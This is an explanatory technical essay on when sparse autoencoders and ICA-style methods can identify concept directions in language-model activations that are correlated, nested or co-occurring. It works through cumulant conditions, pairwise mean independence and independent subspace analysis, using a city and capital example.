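# Correlated and hierarchical concepts in sparse dictionaries: what can still be identified when sources are dependent

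## What does a sparse dictionary assume about the concepts it recovers?

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual entries are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sparse dictionary learning expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, with the aim that each direction stands for one concept. The technique comes from the neuroscience of the 1990s and is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs.

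Whether the directions are the right ones is a question of identifiability. A set of directions is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine it uniquely, up to the order and scale of the directions. The classical arguments for identifiability assume that concepts occur independently, but concepts in text do not. For example, every capital is a city, and texts that mention hospitals tend to mention nurses.

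### The model and its penalties

The model is a weighted sum:

x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries. Each aᵢ is an atom, a direction in the same d-dimensional space, and the atoms are the columns of the matrix A. Each zᵢ is a source, a number giving how strongly concept i is present in this input (zero if it is absent). The list z is the code, and the atoms with non-zero zᵢ are its support.

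Researchers call the claim that networks work this way the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the atoms overlap a little, as long as few concepts are present at once. They call this superposition, and it is why dictionaries usually have more atoms than dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take x = Az with sparse, non-negative codes as a postulate and test what follows from it, because nobody can directly observe a language model's true atoms. "True atoms" therefore always means the atoms assumed to have generated the data.

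The usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, with lighter notation, it computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and b and c are constant offsets. Each entry of f is a latent. The matching row of E is its encoder direction, which largely settles the inputs on which the latent is active. The matching column of D is its decoder direction, the learned atom. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

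The natural penalty would be L0, the number of non-zero coefficients. But small changes to the weights don't change this count, so it provides no useful gradient, and the common substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values. L1 requires atoms of fixed length, because otherwise doubling an atom and halving its coefficient would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. TopK SAEs instead cap L0 directly by keeping the k largest latents on each input and setting the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 version to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-unit layer.

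### Why a good fit settles so little

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly. Take the simplest case, as many atoms as dimensions, and let M be any invertible matrix. Then

x = Az = (AM⁻¹)(Mz)

so the atoms AM⁻¹ with the codes Mz fit exactly as well. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about networks: multiply a word embedding by a random M, multiply the weights that follow by M⁻¹, and the model's behaviour is identical. More data does not help. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put it, accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish among different latent explanations of the same data. With more atoms than dimensions things get worse, because then even a known A allows many codes for the same x.

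The mixing may also be present before any dictionary is trained. Zhou and Klindt (*Complete or Sparse*, 2026) prove that a classifier with enough units, trained to its optimum on data that fit their model, encodes the variables relevant to its labels only up to a linear map. In their simulations of networks with exactly enough units, every network matched the true variables almost perfectly up to such a map, but single units matched single variables only when the variables were sparse and the activations were non-negative.

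Correlations in the data narrow down the mixing matrix A but don't fully determine it. If the sources are uncorrelated, one can whiten the data, which means applying a linear map that makes its components uncorrelated with variance 1. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, points out that this determines the mixing only up to an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection. In two dimensions, A has four unknown entries and the covariance matrix supplies three equations, so one angle stays free. In d dimensions, d(d−1)/2 angles stay free. If the sources are Gaussian, the data cannot determine these angles, because the density of a whitened Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin and rotation leaves it unchanged, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) explain in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep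 learning*.

Independent component analysis (ICA), the classical method for unmixing signals, removes the remaining angles with two assumptions: the sources are statistically independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. Mixtures of such sources are never independent of one another, so one can turn the axes until the components come out independent, and only one position will do, apart from order, sign and scale. (This is Comon's theorem, which the next section takes up.)

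A small example, extended from one of Hyvärinen's, shows how assuming independence affects which directions ICA recovers. The data are four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the points become the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71), with all four combinations of signs equally likely. The new coordinates are independent, so ICA would choose the diagonals.

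Sparsity instead favors the original axes, where each point needs one non-zero coefficient, for an L1 of 1. On the diagonals each point needs two, for an L1 of 1.41. Independence and sparsity therefore recover different "concepts" from the same four points. They would agree if the sources were independent and mostly zero, so people can easily treat them as one principle. They disagree here because the original coordinates are never both non-zero.

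Sparsity is supposed to determine the atoms by restricting where the data can lie. If every input uses few atoms, the data do not fill the space. An input with one active concept lies on a line through the origin, an input with two lies on a plane, and so on. If the atoms are tilted away from these lines and planes, most inputs need more coefficients. An atom lies along the line where several such planes meet, so locating it requires inputs from more than one of them. The concept therefore has to appear with different concepts in different inputs. This is a weaker assumption than independence, but it still constrains how concepts co-occur.

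The L1 penalty also implicitly assumes that latents are independent. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret SAE training as Bayesian estimation, in which a penalty on the code corresponds to a prior probability proportional to exp(−λ × penalty). They use this to show that SAEs treat the codes of successive tokens as independent, although in the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector. Within a single token, the L1 prior exp(−λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)) is likewise a product of one factor per latent, so it treats the latents as independent. This prior allows dependent codes but does not favor them, since two latents that are active together incur the same penalty whether their concepts always occur together or did so by chance. The TopK rule does not factor this way, because the latents share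 k places, but it also treats every set of k latents alike.

An experiment in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) suggests that dependence between concepts matters in practice. The researchers built activations from four concepts with orthogonal atoms in 50 dimensions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, always with amplitude 1. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then let one of the rarer concepts occur only where the common one did, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated concepts, but it failed on the linked pair because of feature absorption, in which a specific concept's latent takes over the direction of a general one. The atoms, the frequencies and the number of latents were the same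 in both runs, so the dependence caused the failure.

### Four departures from independence

Given two concepts, either neither is present, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. If the concepts are independent, their overall frequencies determine how often each of these situations occurs. Real pairs depart from independence in at least four ways, distinguished mostly by which situations never occur.

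| Kind of dependence | Example | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | hospital, nurse | occurs | occurs | more often than chance |
| Nesting | city, capital | occurs | never | occurs |
| Exact co-occurrence | tree, sidewalk (from one window) | never | never | occurs |
| Mutual exclusion | dog, bird (for one animal) | occurs | occurs | never |

Peng and colleagues imagine someone who looks out a window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might coin the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears without a sidewalk. If that never happens, nothing the person sees separates the idea of a tree from the idea of a sidewalk.

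Their recovery theorem requires that, for every pair of concepts i and j, j is absent with at least some fixed probability ρ > 0 when i is present. Ordinary correlated concepts meet this condition, though ρ is smaller when the correlation is stronger. Mutually exclusive concepts meet it trivially. Nested concepts fail it in one direction, since the city is never absent when the capital is present, and concepts that always occur together fail it in both directions.

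Nesting is also fairly common. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs of latents, including chains such as food, potatoes, hash browns. Because these pairs relate learned latents, they are indirect evidence about the underlying concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic benchmark to resemble real activations. They placed 10,880 of its 16,384 concepts in hierarchies, made siblings mutually exclusive, and added weak correlations.

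### Whether a concept occurs, and how strongly

The table covers only whether sources are present. A source also has a strength, which can depend on the strength of another source. We can write zᵢ as the product of a presence (0 or 1) and an amplitude (a positive number). The synthetic benchmark generates its data by first randomly drawing which concepts fire, with correlations between them, and then drawing the magnitude of each.

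Amplitudes are *free* if, given which concepts are present, their strengths vary independently. They are *tied* if one concept's strength determines the other's, for instance because their ratio is constant or both strengths are constant. Elhage and colleagues' toy data have free amplitudes. A bundle of concepts such as fur, ears and eyes switches on and off as a unit, but each member's strength is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include an option that partly ties amplitudes by scaling a child's magnitude by its parent's. Dependence in strength can also occur on its own. Hyvärinen describes signals that are uncorrelated but become stronger and weaker together, and he reports that ICA seems fairly robust to some violations of independence of this sort.

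The distinction changes what is recoverable. Consider two concepts that always occur together. With tied amplitudes in a constant ratio, every input that contains them lies on one line, and no method whatever can divide that line into two atoms. With free amplitudes the inputs spread over a parallelogram whose edges run along the two atoms. ICA, run on those inputs alone, could find the edges, because the strengths are independent and not Gaussian. A count of non-zero coefficients could not, since other pairs of directions in the same plane also rebuild the inputs with two coefficients each. Peng and colleagues write that exactly co-occurring concepts are impossible to disentangle. That is right for a method that relies on reconstruction and L0, and too strong for one that also exploits the shape of the amplitude distribution. (The network may settle the matter first. In Elhage and colleagues'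 experiments, when there was room for only one of two such concepts a and b, the network stored the combination (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference.)

Peng and colleagues' theorem also requires that, given the support, the amplitudes have a density that stays between two positive bounds over their whole range, a condition that tied amplitudes violate.

### City and capital

In the example used throughout, the concept *city* is present in 10% of tokens. The concept *capital* is present in 20% of those, so in 2% of all tokens, and never without *city*. Unless stated otherwise, both concepts have amplitude 1, and their atoms, a_city and a_capital, are orthogonal unit vectors. The data then consist of three points: the origin (90% of tokens), a_city (8%) and a_city + a_capital (2%). The correlation between the two concepts is about 0.43.

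This small data set violates both of Peng and colleagues' conditions, and ICA's independence assumption too, in any basis. Two independent sources that each take at least two values produce at least four combinations, but this data set has only three distinct points, and changing the basis doesn't add another.

The three points also don't have to be described as a nested pair. If we keep the atom a_city but replace a_capital with the sum a_city + a_capital, an ordinary city has the code (1, 0) and a capital has the code (0, 1). The reconstruction is still exact, but the sources are now "city that is not a capital" and "capital", which are mutually exclusive. The three points, their frequencies and the plane they lie in are the same under both dictionaries, but the second atom and the meaning of the first source are different.

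Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they left the question open. When concepts are dependent, we can ask for each property of a recovered basis whether it is a fact about the data or a result of the method chosen.

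## How much dependence can linear source separation tolerate?

Linear unmixing can identify atoms without full independence between sources. For the case with exactly as many atoms as dimensions, statisticians have worked out how much dependence is allowed. Roughly, how widely a source varies may depend on the values of the other sources, but its average may not. City and capital violate this condition because the average of each depends on the other.

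### Comon's theorem

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved the theorem behind ICA. Suppose x = Az, where A is square and invertible and the sources z are mutually independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian. Then any other factorization of x into an invertible matrix times independent sources has the same atoms, up to order and scale. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, notes that the limit on Gaussian sources need only be assumed for one of the two factorizations, because both must contain the same number of Gaussian sources.

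The idea is easiest to see through cumulants, which Comon himself used to measure dependence. Cumulants extend covariance to products of three or more variables. With the means subtracted, the first few are

second order: Cᵢⱼ = E[zᵢzⱼ]

third order: Tᵢⱼₖ = E[zᵢzⱼzₖ]

fourth order: Tᵢⱼₖₗ = E[zᵢzⱼzₖzₗ] − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ

The subtraction in the last line removes what the covariances alone would produce if the variables were Gaussian. The cumulants of order r form an array with r indices, called the cumulant tensor. Each diagonal entry describes a single source. For sources of variance 1, Tᵢᵢᵢ is the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and Tᵢᵢᵢᵢ is the excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's).

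If the sources are independent, the off-diagonal entries are zero at every order. For a Gaussian source, the diagonal entries are also zero from the third order up. The Gaussian is the only distribution whose cumulants all vanish beyond some order, so a non-Gaussian source whose cumulants exist has a non-zero diagonal entry at some order above the second.

Whitening leaves only a rotation or reflection to find. Take two independent sources and turn the axes by an angle θ, writing c for cos θ and s for sin θ. The off-diagonal entries of the third-order tensor become

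T′₁₁₂ = cs(cT₁₁₁ + sT₂₂₂)

T′₁₂₂ = cs(sT₁₁₁ − cT₂₂₂)

Their squares add up to c²s²(T₁₁₁² + T₂₂₂²). This is zero only if cs = 0, which means a turn by a multiple of 90 degrees that merely relabels or flips the axes, or if neither source is skewed. Any other turn makes the tensor non-diagonal, so the diagonal form picks out the true axes. (At second order the corresponding entry is cs(C₁₁ − C₂₂), which is zero at every angle once whitening has made the variances equal.)

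Comon's theorem doesn't require the cumulants to exist. It follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of the 1950s, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, remark that the ICA literature relies on this result implicitly and rarely explains its derivation in detail. The cumulant argument is less general, but it shows which parts of independence the proof uses.

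### Sources that share a scale

*Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) extends the single-tensor calculation above to any number of uncorrelated sources. It proves that the atoms are identifiable if one cumulant tensor of order three or higher is diagonal, with at most one zero on its diagonal. The sources may still depend on one another in ways that appear only in cumulants of other orders.

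Some common kinds of dependence violate even this condition. In the common-variance model, every source is a product zᵢ = τηᵢ, where the ηᵢ are independent with mean zero and τ is a positive random number that all the sources share. Stock returns are a standard example, since many of them become more volatile at the same time. The sources are uncorrelated because E[ηᵢηⱼ] = 0, but their squares are correlated. If the ηᵢ have variance 1, then E[zᵢ²zⱼ²] = E[τ⁴], which exceeds E[zᵢ²]E[zⱼ²] = (E[τ²])² whenever τ varies. The fourth-order tensor therefore has non-zero off-diagonal entries Tᵢᵢⱼⱼ, and Comon's theorem doesn't apply.

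Other entries are still zero, such as E[zᵢzⱼ³] = E[τ⁴]E[ηᵢ]E[ηⱼ³] = 0, because ηᵢ has mean zero. A fourth-order entry can be non-zero only if each index appears an even number of times. Mesters and Zwiernik show that this pattern of zeros is enough to determine the atoms, as long as the ηᵢ have different fourth moments. If the ηᵢ are skewed, the simpler condition applies because the third-order tensor is still diagonal.

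Wrongly assuming independence causes errors that more data does not remove. In Mesters and Zwiernik's simulations of this model, the errors of FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, stayed about the same as the sample grew, while those of estimators based on the weaker zero patterns shrank.

### The weakest sufficient condition

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, extend these results to pairwise mean independence, which requires

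E[zᵢ | zⱼ] = E[zᵢ] for every i ≠ j

Under this condition, knowing one source may change the spread or shape of another's distribution, but not its mean. The condition is weaker than independence and stronger than being uncorrelated. For example, if z is a standard Gaussian, z and z² are uncorrelated, but they violate the condition because the expected value of z² given z is z², which varies with z. The shared-scale sources satisfy it: E[zᵢ | zⱼ] = E[τ | zⱼ]E[ηᵢ] = 0. This remains true even if each source has its own scale and the scales are correlated.

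Pairwise mean independence corresponds to a pattern of zeros in the cumulant tensors. With means subtracted, E[zᵢzⱼʳ⁻¹] = E[zⱼʳ⁻¹E[zᵢ | zⱼ]] = 0, and the cumulant with the same indices vanishes too:

T(i, j, …, j) = 0 for every i ≠ j

If the sources are pairwise mean independent, a tensor entry must be zero when one index appears once and a single other index fills all the remaining places. Conversely, if these entries are zero at every order and the distribution's tails are light enough, the sources are pairwise mean independent. This constraint is much looser than the diagonal tensor that full independence requires. With ten sources, a fourth-order tensor has 715 distinct entries, of which 10 can be nonzero under independence and 625 under pairwise mean independence.

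These few zeros suffice for a geometric reason. The order-r cumulant of the whitened data projected onto a unit vector u is a function of u. For r = 4, this function is the kurtosis in direction u. The entries T(i, j, …, j) are, up to a constant factor, the slopes of this function at axis j. If they are all zero, the function is stationary there, so a small turn away from the axis doesn't change its value to first order. The true axes are therefore perpendicular directions at which the function is stationary. Most tensors have no complete set of such directions. Ribot and colleagues use their earlier theorem that a tensor with one complete set generally has only one.

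"Generally" excludes some cases that Comon's theorem covers. At third order, the set is unique if and only if at most one source has a third cumulant of zero. At fourth order, all the sources must have different fourth cumulants. For example, two independent, non-Gaussian sources with the same symmetric distribution satisfy Comon's conditions but neither the third-order nor the fourth-order condition.

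The four points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) from the previous section are such a case. ICA recovers the diagonals, on which the coordinates are independent. But the original coordinates are pairwise mean independent. If the first is 1 or −1, the second is 0, and if the first is 0, the second is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is still 0. Both bases therefore satisfy mean independence. The third and fourth cumulant tensors can't separate them under that assumption, because the third cumulants are all zero and the fourth cumulants are equal within each basis. Weakening independence to mean independence allows more kinds of data, but it can leave more than one basis possible.

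Ribot and colleagues also prove that the condition is the weakest of its kind. If one source in a single pair isn't mean independent of the other, a generic cumulant tensor no longer determines the atoms, even if all the other conditions hold. Suppose there are two sources and only T₁₂₂₂ has to vanish. Then axis 2 must be a direction where kurtosis is stationary, and axis 1 is perpendicular to it. Kurtosis is stationary at both its maximum and its minimum, and those two directions are generally not perpendicular. Axis 2 could be either one, so at least two different pairs of atoms fit.

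The theorem covers all orders from three up, but this argument is convincing only for even ones. At odd orders, the maximum and minimum occur at opposite points on the same line, so they give only one direction. An argument for odd orders therefore needs another stationary direction, which some tensors lack. For example, x³ + xy² is stationary on the unit circle only along the x-axis.

Individual distributions can also be exceptions to the limit. Ribot and colleagues pair a standard Gaussian z₁ with z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2, whose expected value depends on z₁. The fourth-order tensor still has the required zeros, and the fourth cumulants differ (0 and 12), so the atoms are recoverable. Maximality concerns assumptions about a whole class of sources, and it doesn't rule out help from a different sort of assumption, such as one about which combinations of values can occur together.

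### What happens in practice

Hyvärinen observed that ICA seems fairly robust when signals grow stronger and weaker together, which fits this theory. Under pairwise mean independence, the true axes remain a stationary point of a standard cumulant-based ICA objective. But if the off-diagonal entries are large, the objective may have a higher peak elsewhere.

Ribot and colleagues tested this by blending an independent pair of sources with a pair that was only pairwise mean independent, drawing a million samples at each blend. The ICA methods recovered the true axes when the dependent pair's share was small but failed once it reached about 0.6. An algorithm that imposed only the weaker zero conditions recovered the axes at every blend.

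They also analysed recordings of brain electrical activity, reduced to five components. In the best basis they found under independence, the off-diagonal entries, which should be zero, amounted to 54% of the tensor's overall size. Under pairwise mean independence, the entries that should be zero amounted to only 9%. Part of that gap is expected, because pairwise mean independence requires 20 of the tensor's 70 distinct entries to be zero, while independence requires 65. Still, these sources seem far from independent in any basis the algorithms found.

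The algorithm doesn't scale well. It searches from random starting points, and in the simulations the number of starts it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² for n sources. With 25 starts, it failed at five sources. The result is useful here because it describes what the data determine, but the algorithm isn't a practical way to decompose activations with hundreds of dimensions.

### City and capital fail the condition

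In the running example, *city* has a mean of 0.1, and *capital*, which never occurs without *city*, has a mean of 0.02. Their covariance is therefore 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.018, which corresponds to the correlation of about 0.43.

The expected value of *capital* is 0.2 if *city* is present and 0 otherwise. The expected value of *city* is 1 if *capital* is present and about 0.08 otherwise. Mean independence therefore fails in both directions. The pattern requires the third-order tensor entries T(capital, city, city) and T(city, capital, capital) to be zero, but they are 0.0144 and 0.0173.

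No linear change of basis makes these data pairwise mean independent. In any basis, each of the two coordinates takes two or three distinct values across the three data points. If one takes three, its value identifies the point and so determines the other coordinate, which rules out mean independence. If both take two, the points fill three of the four possible combinations. Then one value of the first coordinate leaves the second uncertain while the other value fixes it, so the second coordinate's conditional averages differ.

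Whitening makes matters worse for methods that then look for perpendicular axes. Let C be the covariance matrix of the sources and B the matrix of atoms after whitening. The whitened data have the identity as their covariance, so

BCBᵀ = I, and therefore BᵀB = C⁻¹

If the sources are uncorrelated, C is diagonal and so is BᵀB, which means that the whitened atoms are perpendicular. For two sources with correlation ρ, inverting C gives

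cosine of the angle between the whitened atoms = −ρ

(With more sources, ρ becomes the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after adjusting linearly for all the others.) For city and capital, the cosine is −0.43, an angle of about 115 degrees. The angle between the original atoms doesn't enter the formula, so it makes no difference that they were perpendicular. A method that returns perpendicular axes after whitening can't return both atoms, whatever criterion it uses to choose the rotation and however much data it has.

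Because the recovered sources must be uncorrelated, if the method gets a_city exactly right, the second atom must point along a_capital + 0.92a_city. If it gets a_capital right instead, the first atom must point along a_city + 0.2a_capital. The coefficients are the differences between the conditional averages above. *Capital* raises the expected value of *city* by 0.92, and *city* raises the expected value of *capital* by 0.2.

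The first of these pairs is close to the alternative dictionary from the previous section, whose atoms are a_city and a_city + a_capital. The sources in that dictionary, "city that is not a capital" and "capital", have a correlation of only −0.04, so its atoms are about 88 degrees apart after whitening. It therefore comes much closer to meeting the requirement of perpendicular axes than the dictionary we assumed generated the data.

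Not every method has this problem. Forré describes a gradient algorithm for ICA that searches over all invertible matrices, though it still models the sources as independent. Sparse autoencoders don't require perpendicular atoms either, so whitening can't explain why the autoencoder in *A is for Absorption* failed on a nested pair.

### Why the sign of a source matters

The shared-scale model's success depends on ηᵢ being positive and negative in equal measure. A larger scale then pushes zᵢ equally far in both directions, so the average of zᵢ given zⱼ stays at zero. If ηᵢ can't be negative, its average is above zero, and a larger scale raises the expected value of every source. The model may therefore be a poor description of concepts that occur together, even though a common topic could strengthen many of them at once.

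Take fur and ears, which switch on together in 10% of inputs. Suppose first that each has a strength drawn independently and evenly from −1 to 1. Given that ears are present, the expected value of fur is 0, just as it is overall. The sources are pairwise mean independent despite always occurring together. (With different strength distributions, and so different fourth cumulants, the atoms would also be identifiable.)

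If the strengths are instead drawn from 0 to 1, as in the toy data of Elhage and colleagues, the expected value of fur is 0.5 when ears are present and 0 when they are absent. The correlation between fur and ears is 0.73, and their atoms are 137 degrees apart after whitening. Only the signed version satisfies the condition, even though the pattern of presence is the same in both. Subtracting the mean from each source doesn't fix this, because the two conditional averages still differ by 0.5.

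Sparse autoencoders and the theories of concepts built around them usually use non-negative codes. For concepts that are either present or absent, the expected value of one given another is a conditional probability, so pairwise mean independence is the same as pairwise independence. All four kinds of dependence in the previous section's table violate it. If concepts vary in strength, they can be dependent but still mean independent. For example, a concept could appear twice as often alongside another but be half as strong, so that its average stays the same. The average would have to stay the same at every strength of the other concept, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

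Theorems that seem to allow a lot of dependence offer little for concept dictionaries, because they tolerate dependence between the magnitudes of signed sources, whereas co-occurrence between non-negative sources mostly changes averages. One response is to look for groups of sources that are independent of other groups, rather than for single directions. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, trace this extension of ICA to Cardoso.

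### More atoms than dimensions

The identifiability results above for dependent sources all assume that A is square and invertible, but sparse dictionaries usually have more atoms than dimensions. In that case, no linear map recovers the sources from x, and whitening can't make all the atoms perpendicular, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

When the sources are fully independent, some atoms can be identified even if A isn't square. This follows from a 1973 result by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, which Forré uses to derive Comon's theorem. If no two atoms in a description of the data are proportional, the atoms of the non-Gaussian sources must appear in every other such description, up to order and scale. The atoms can therefore be identifiable even when a single x doesn't determine its code. For sources that are only pairwise mean independent, Ribot and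 colleagues leave the case of unequal dimensions open.

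## When single directions are lost, can subspaces still be recovered?

ICA fails on city and capital because it requires two independent sources, and no basis contains two. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) has the more modest aim of sorting the sources into groups that are independent of one another, while the sources within a group may depend on each other in any way. It can recover the subspace that a group's atoms span even when it can't recover the atoms. For city and capital, that subspace is the plane through a_city and a_capital.

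### Independent groups of sources

With one term per group, the model becomes

x = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A_K s_K

Here s_k is a list of n_k sources, and the columns of A_k are their atoms. The groups are independent of one another, and the full matrix of atoms is still square and invertible. If every group has one member, the model is ICA.

Cardoso introduced the model in 1998. Two years later, Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images a special case in which all groups have the same size and all directions within a group are equivalent, so only the length of s_k matters. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, points out that Cardoso gave no proof that the groups are unique, and that later proofs assumed groups of one fixed size. That assumption excludes simple cases such as a dependent pair plus a single source, where no division into equal groups makes the groups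 independent. Making the groups "as independent as possible" then gives a result that depends on the algorithm.

Theis instead determines the group sizes from the data. He defines a group as irreducible if no invertible linear map splits off an independent part of it, and he requires every group to be irreducible. Without this requirement, putting all the sources in a single group would always count as a solution. A solution that meets the requirement always exists, because one can keep splitting the data into independent parts until no part can be split further.

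It isn't obvious that splitting in a different order leads to the same groups. Theis sketched a proof that it does, and Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, proved uniqueness for data with finite covariance. Suppose that the data have no independent Gaussian part. Then any two decompositions into independent, irreducible groups have the same number of groups and the same group sizes. After reordering, they are related by

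s′_k = M_k s_k and A′_k = A_k M_k⁻¹

where M_k is an invertible matrix that acts only inside group k. (If there is a Gaussian part, the data determine its subspace as a whole but no axes inside it.)

The matrices M_k cancel in the product, so A′_k s′_k = A_k s_k. The data therefore determine each group's subspace and, for every input, the group's contribution to x. An analyst can subtract that contribution or plot its distribution. But independence gives no reason to choose one set of axes inside the group over another.

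After whitening, M_k must be orthogonal, because each group's covariance must be the identity both before and after M_k is applied. This leaves n(n−1)/2 free angles for a group of n sources. Independent groups are also uncorrelated, so their subspaces are perpendicular after whitening. The whitened atoms of city and capital are 115 degrees apart, but this is a problem only within their plane.

*Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (Chen, Hansen and Tong, 2026) applies the theorem to financial data, where the sources in a group share a random scale and can be skewed. Skewness does not fix the axes within a group. It reveals one more vector per group, the direction of the group's asymmetry, but that vector's coordinates rotate with the axes, and the same number of angles stays free. However, when shared-scale sources are mean independent and have different fourth cumulants, the previous section's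 results identify single atoms inside a group that ISA does not separate.

### City and capital form one block

As the first section noted, city and capital take only three joint values in any basis. Two independent, non-constant sources would take at least four, so the pair is irreducible however often each of the three values occurs.

If we add a third concept, *French* (the text is in French), that occurs independently of the other two, the uniqueness theorem applies with one block of size two and one of size one. The data determine a_French up to scale, as in ICA, but they determine only the plane spanned by a_city and a_capital. Any pair of linearly independent directions in that plane is a valid ISA solution, whether a_city and a_capital or a_city and a_city + a_capital.

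The counting argument extends to whole hierarchies. Take n concepts in a tree, all with amplitude 1, where each child occurs only with its parent and siblings exclude one another. The most specific concept present then fixes the whole code, so there are n + 1 possible codes, including the one with no concepts. Suppose that each of them occurs and that a change of basis splits the n dimensions into independent parts of p and q dimensions. The first part needs at least p + 1 values to fill its dimensions and the second at least q + 1, which makes at least

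(p + 1)(q + 1) = n + 1 + pq

combinations. That is pq too many. The entire tree is one irreducible block, however large it is.

Letting the strengths vary doesn't produce a basis with independent coordinates. Suppose that city and capital have independent, continuously distributed strengths when present. In any basis, the coordinates u and v are both zero on exactly the 90% of tokens with neither concept, so independence would require P(u = 0) × P(v = 0) = 0.9. The tokens with u = 0 lie on one line through the origin, and those with v = 0 lie on another. The line along a_city contains 98% of tokens (the origin and the ordinary cities), and every other line contains only the 90% at the origin. The product is therefore at most 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, which is less than the required 0.9.

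By the same calculation, any correlation between the presence of two concepts, however weak, makes the pair irreducible. Hospital and nurse form a block. So do fur and ears, which always switch on together, even if their strengths are independent. (The pair does split on the inputs that contain both, so the blocks depend on which inputs go into the analysis.)

### Running ICA first and grouping afterwards

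Searching directly for independent groups requires estimating the dependence among several variables at once, which takes a lot of computation. Cardoso noticed that it often works to run ordinary ICA as though all the sources were independent, then sort its components into groups.

Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2006), in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, worked out a condition under which the shortcut is correct. Their argument uses differential entropy H, a measure of how unpredictable a continuous variable is. After whitening, the estimated coordinates y are an orthogonal matrix W times the true coordinates s, and ICA minimises the sum of the entropies H(yᵢ). The condition is that, for the sources u₁, …, uₙ of any one group and any weights whose squares add up to 1,

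H(w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + wₙ²H(uₙ)

In other words, mixing the sources of a group must not lower the entropy below the weighted average. Independent variables always satisfy this inequality, so it also holds for mixtures across groups. Each estimated coordinate therefore has

H(yᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² H(sⱼ)

The squares in each column of W add up to 1, so summing over i shows that the total entropy of y is at least that of s. The true coordinates therefore minimise ICA's objective, and the only remaining step is to group them into subspaces.

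Szabó and colleagues list several kinds of source groups that meet the condition or a version of it that is sufficient for ISA. One kind is groups with elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids. Another is pairs whose density is unchanged by a quarter turn. These include pairs whose density is unchanged both by swapping the two sources and by flipping the sign of either one.

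Sparse concepts meet none of these conditions. Differential entropy requires a density, but a concept that is absent from most inputs has a point mass at zero. Noise would smooth out the point masses, but city and capital would still form a triangle after whitening, and a 90-degree rotation would change that triangle. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the shortcut might still work. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues (2007), in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, note that it succeeds for many distributions, although there is no general proof.

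Theis ran three standard ICA algorithms 100 times each on a mixture of one irreducible pair and one single source. None ever recovered the original mixing matrix, as expected with a dependent pair, but JADE and Extended Infomax separated the pair from the single source. FastICA did not. Theis also proves that, for algorithms that work like JADE, a correct division into blocks is a local optimum of the objective, though the objective may have other optima.

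Clustering components by their pairwise dependence can find some groups but miss others. Póczos and colleagues clustered ICA components this way on 4,800 computer-generated faces and got four groups, which corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the facial profile and the eyes. The method would miss a group of three concepts that are each present half the time, where the third is present exactly when only one of the other two is. Any two of these concepts are independent, but the three together take only four joint values. This is n + 1 for n = 3, so the triple is irreducible by the count above.

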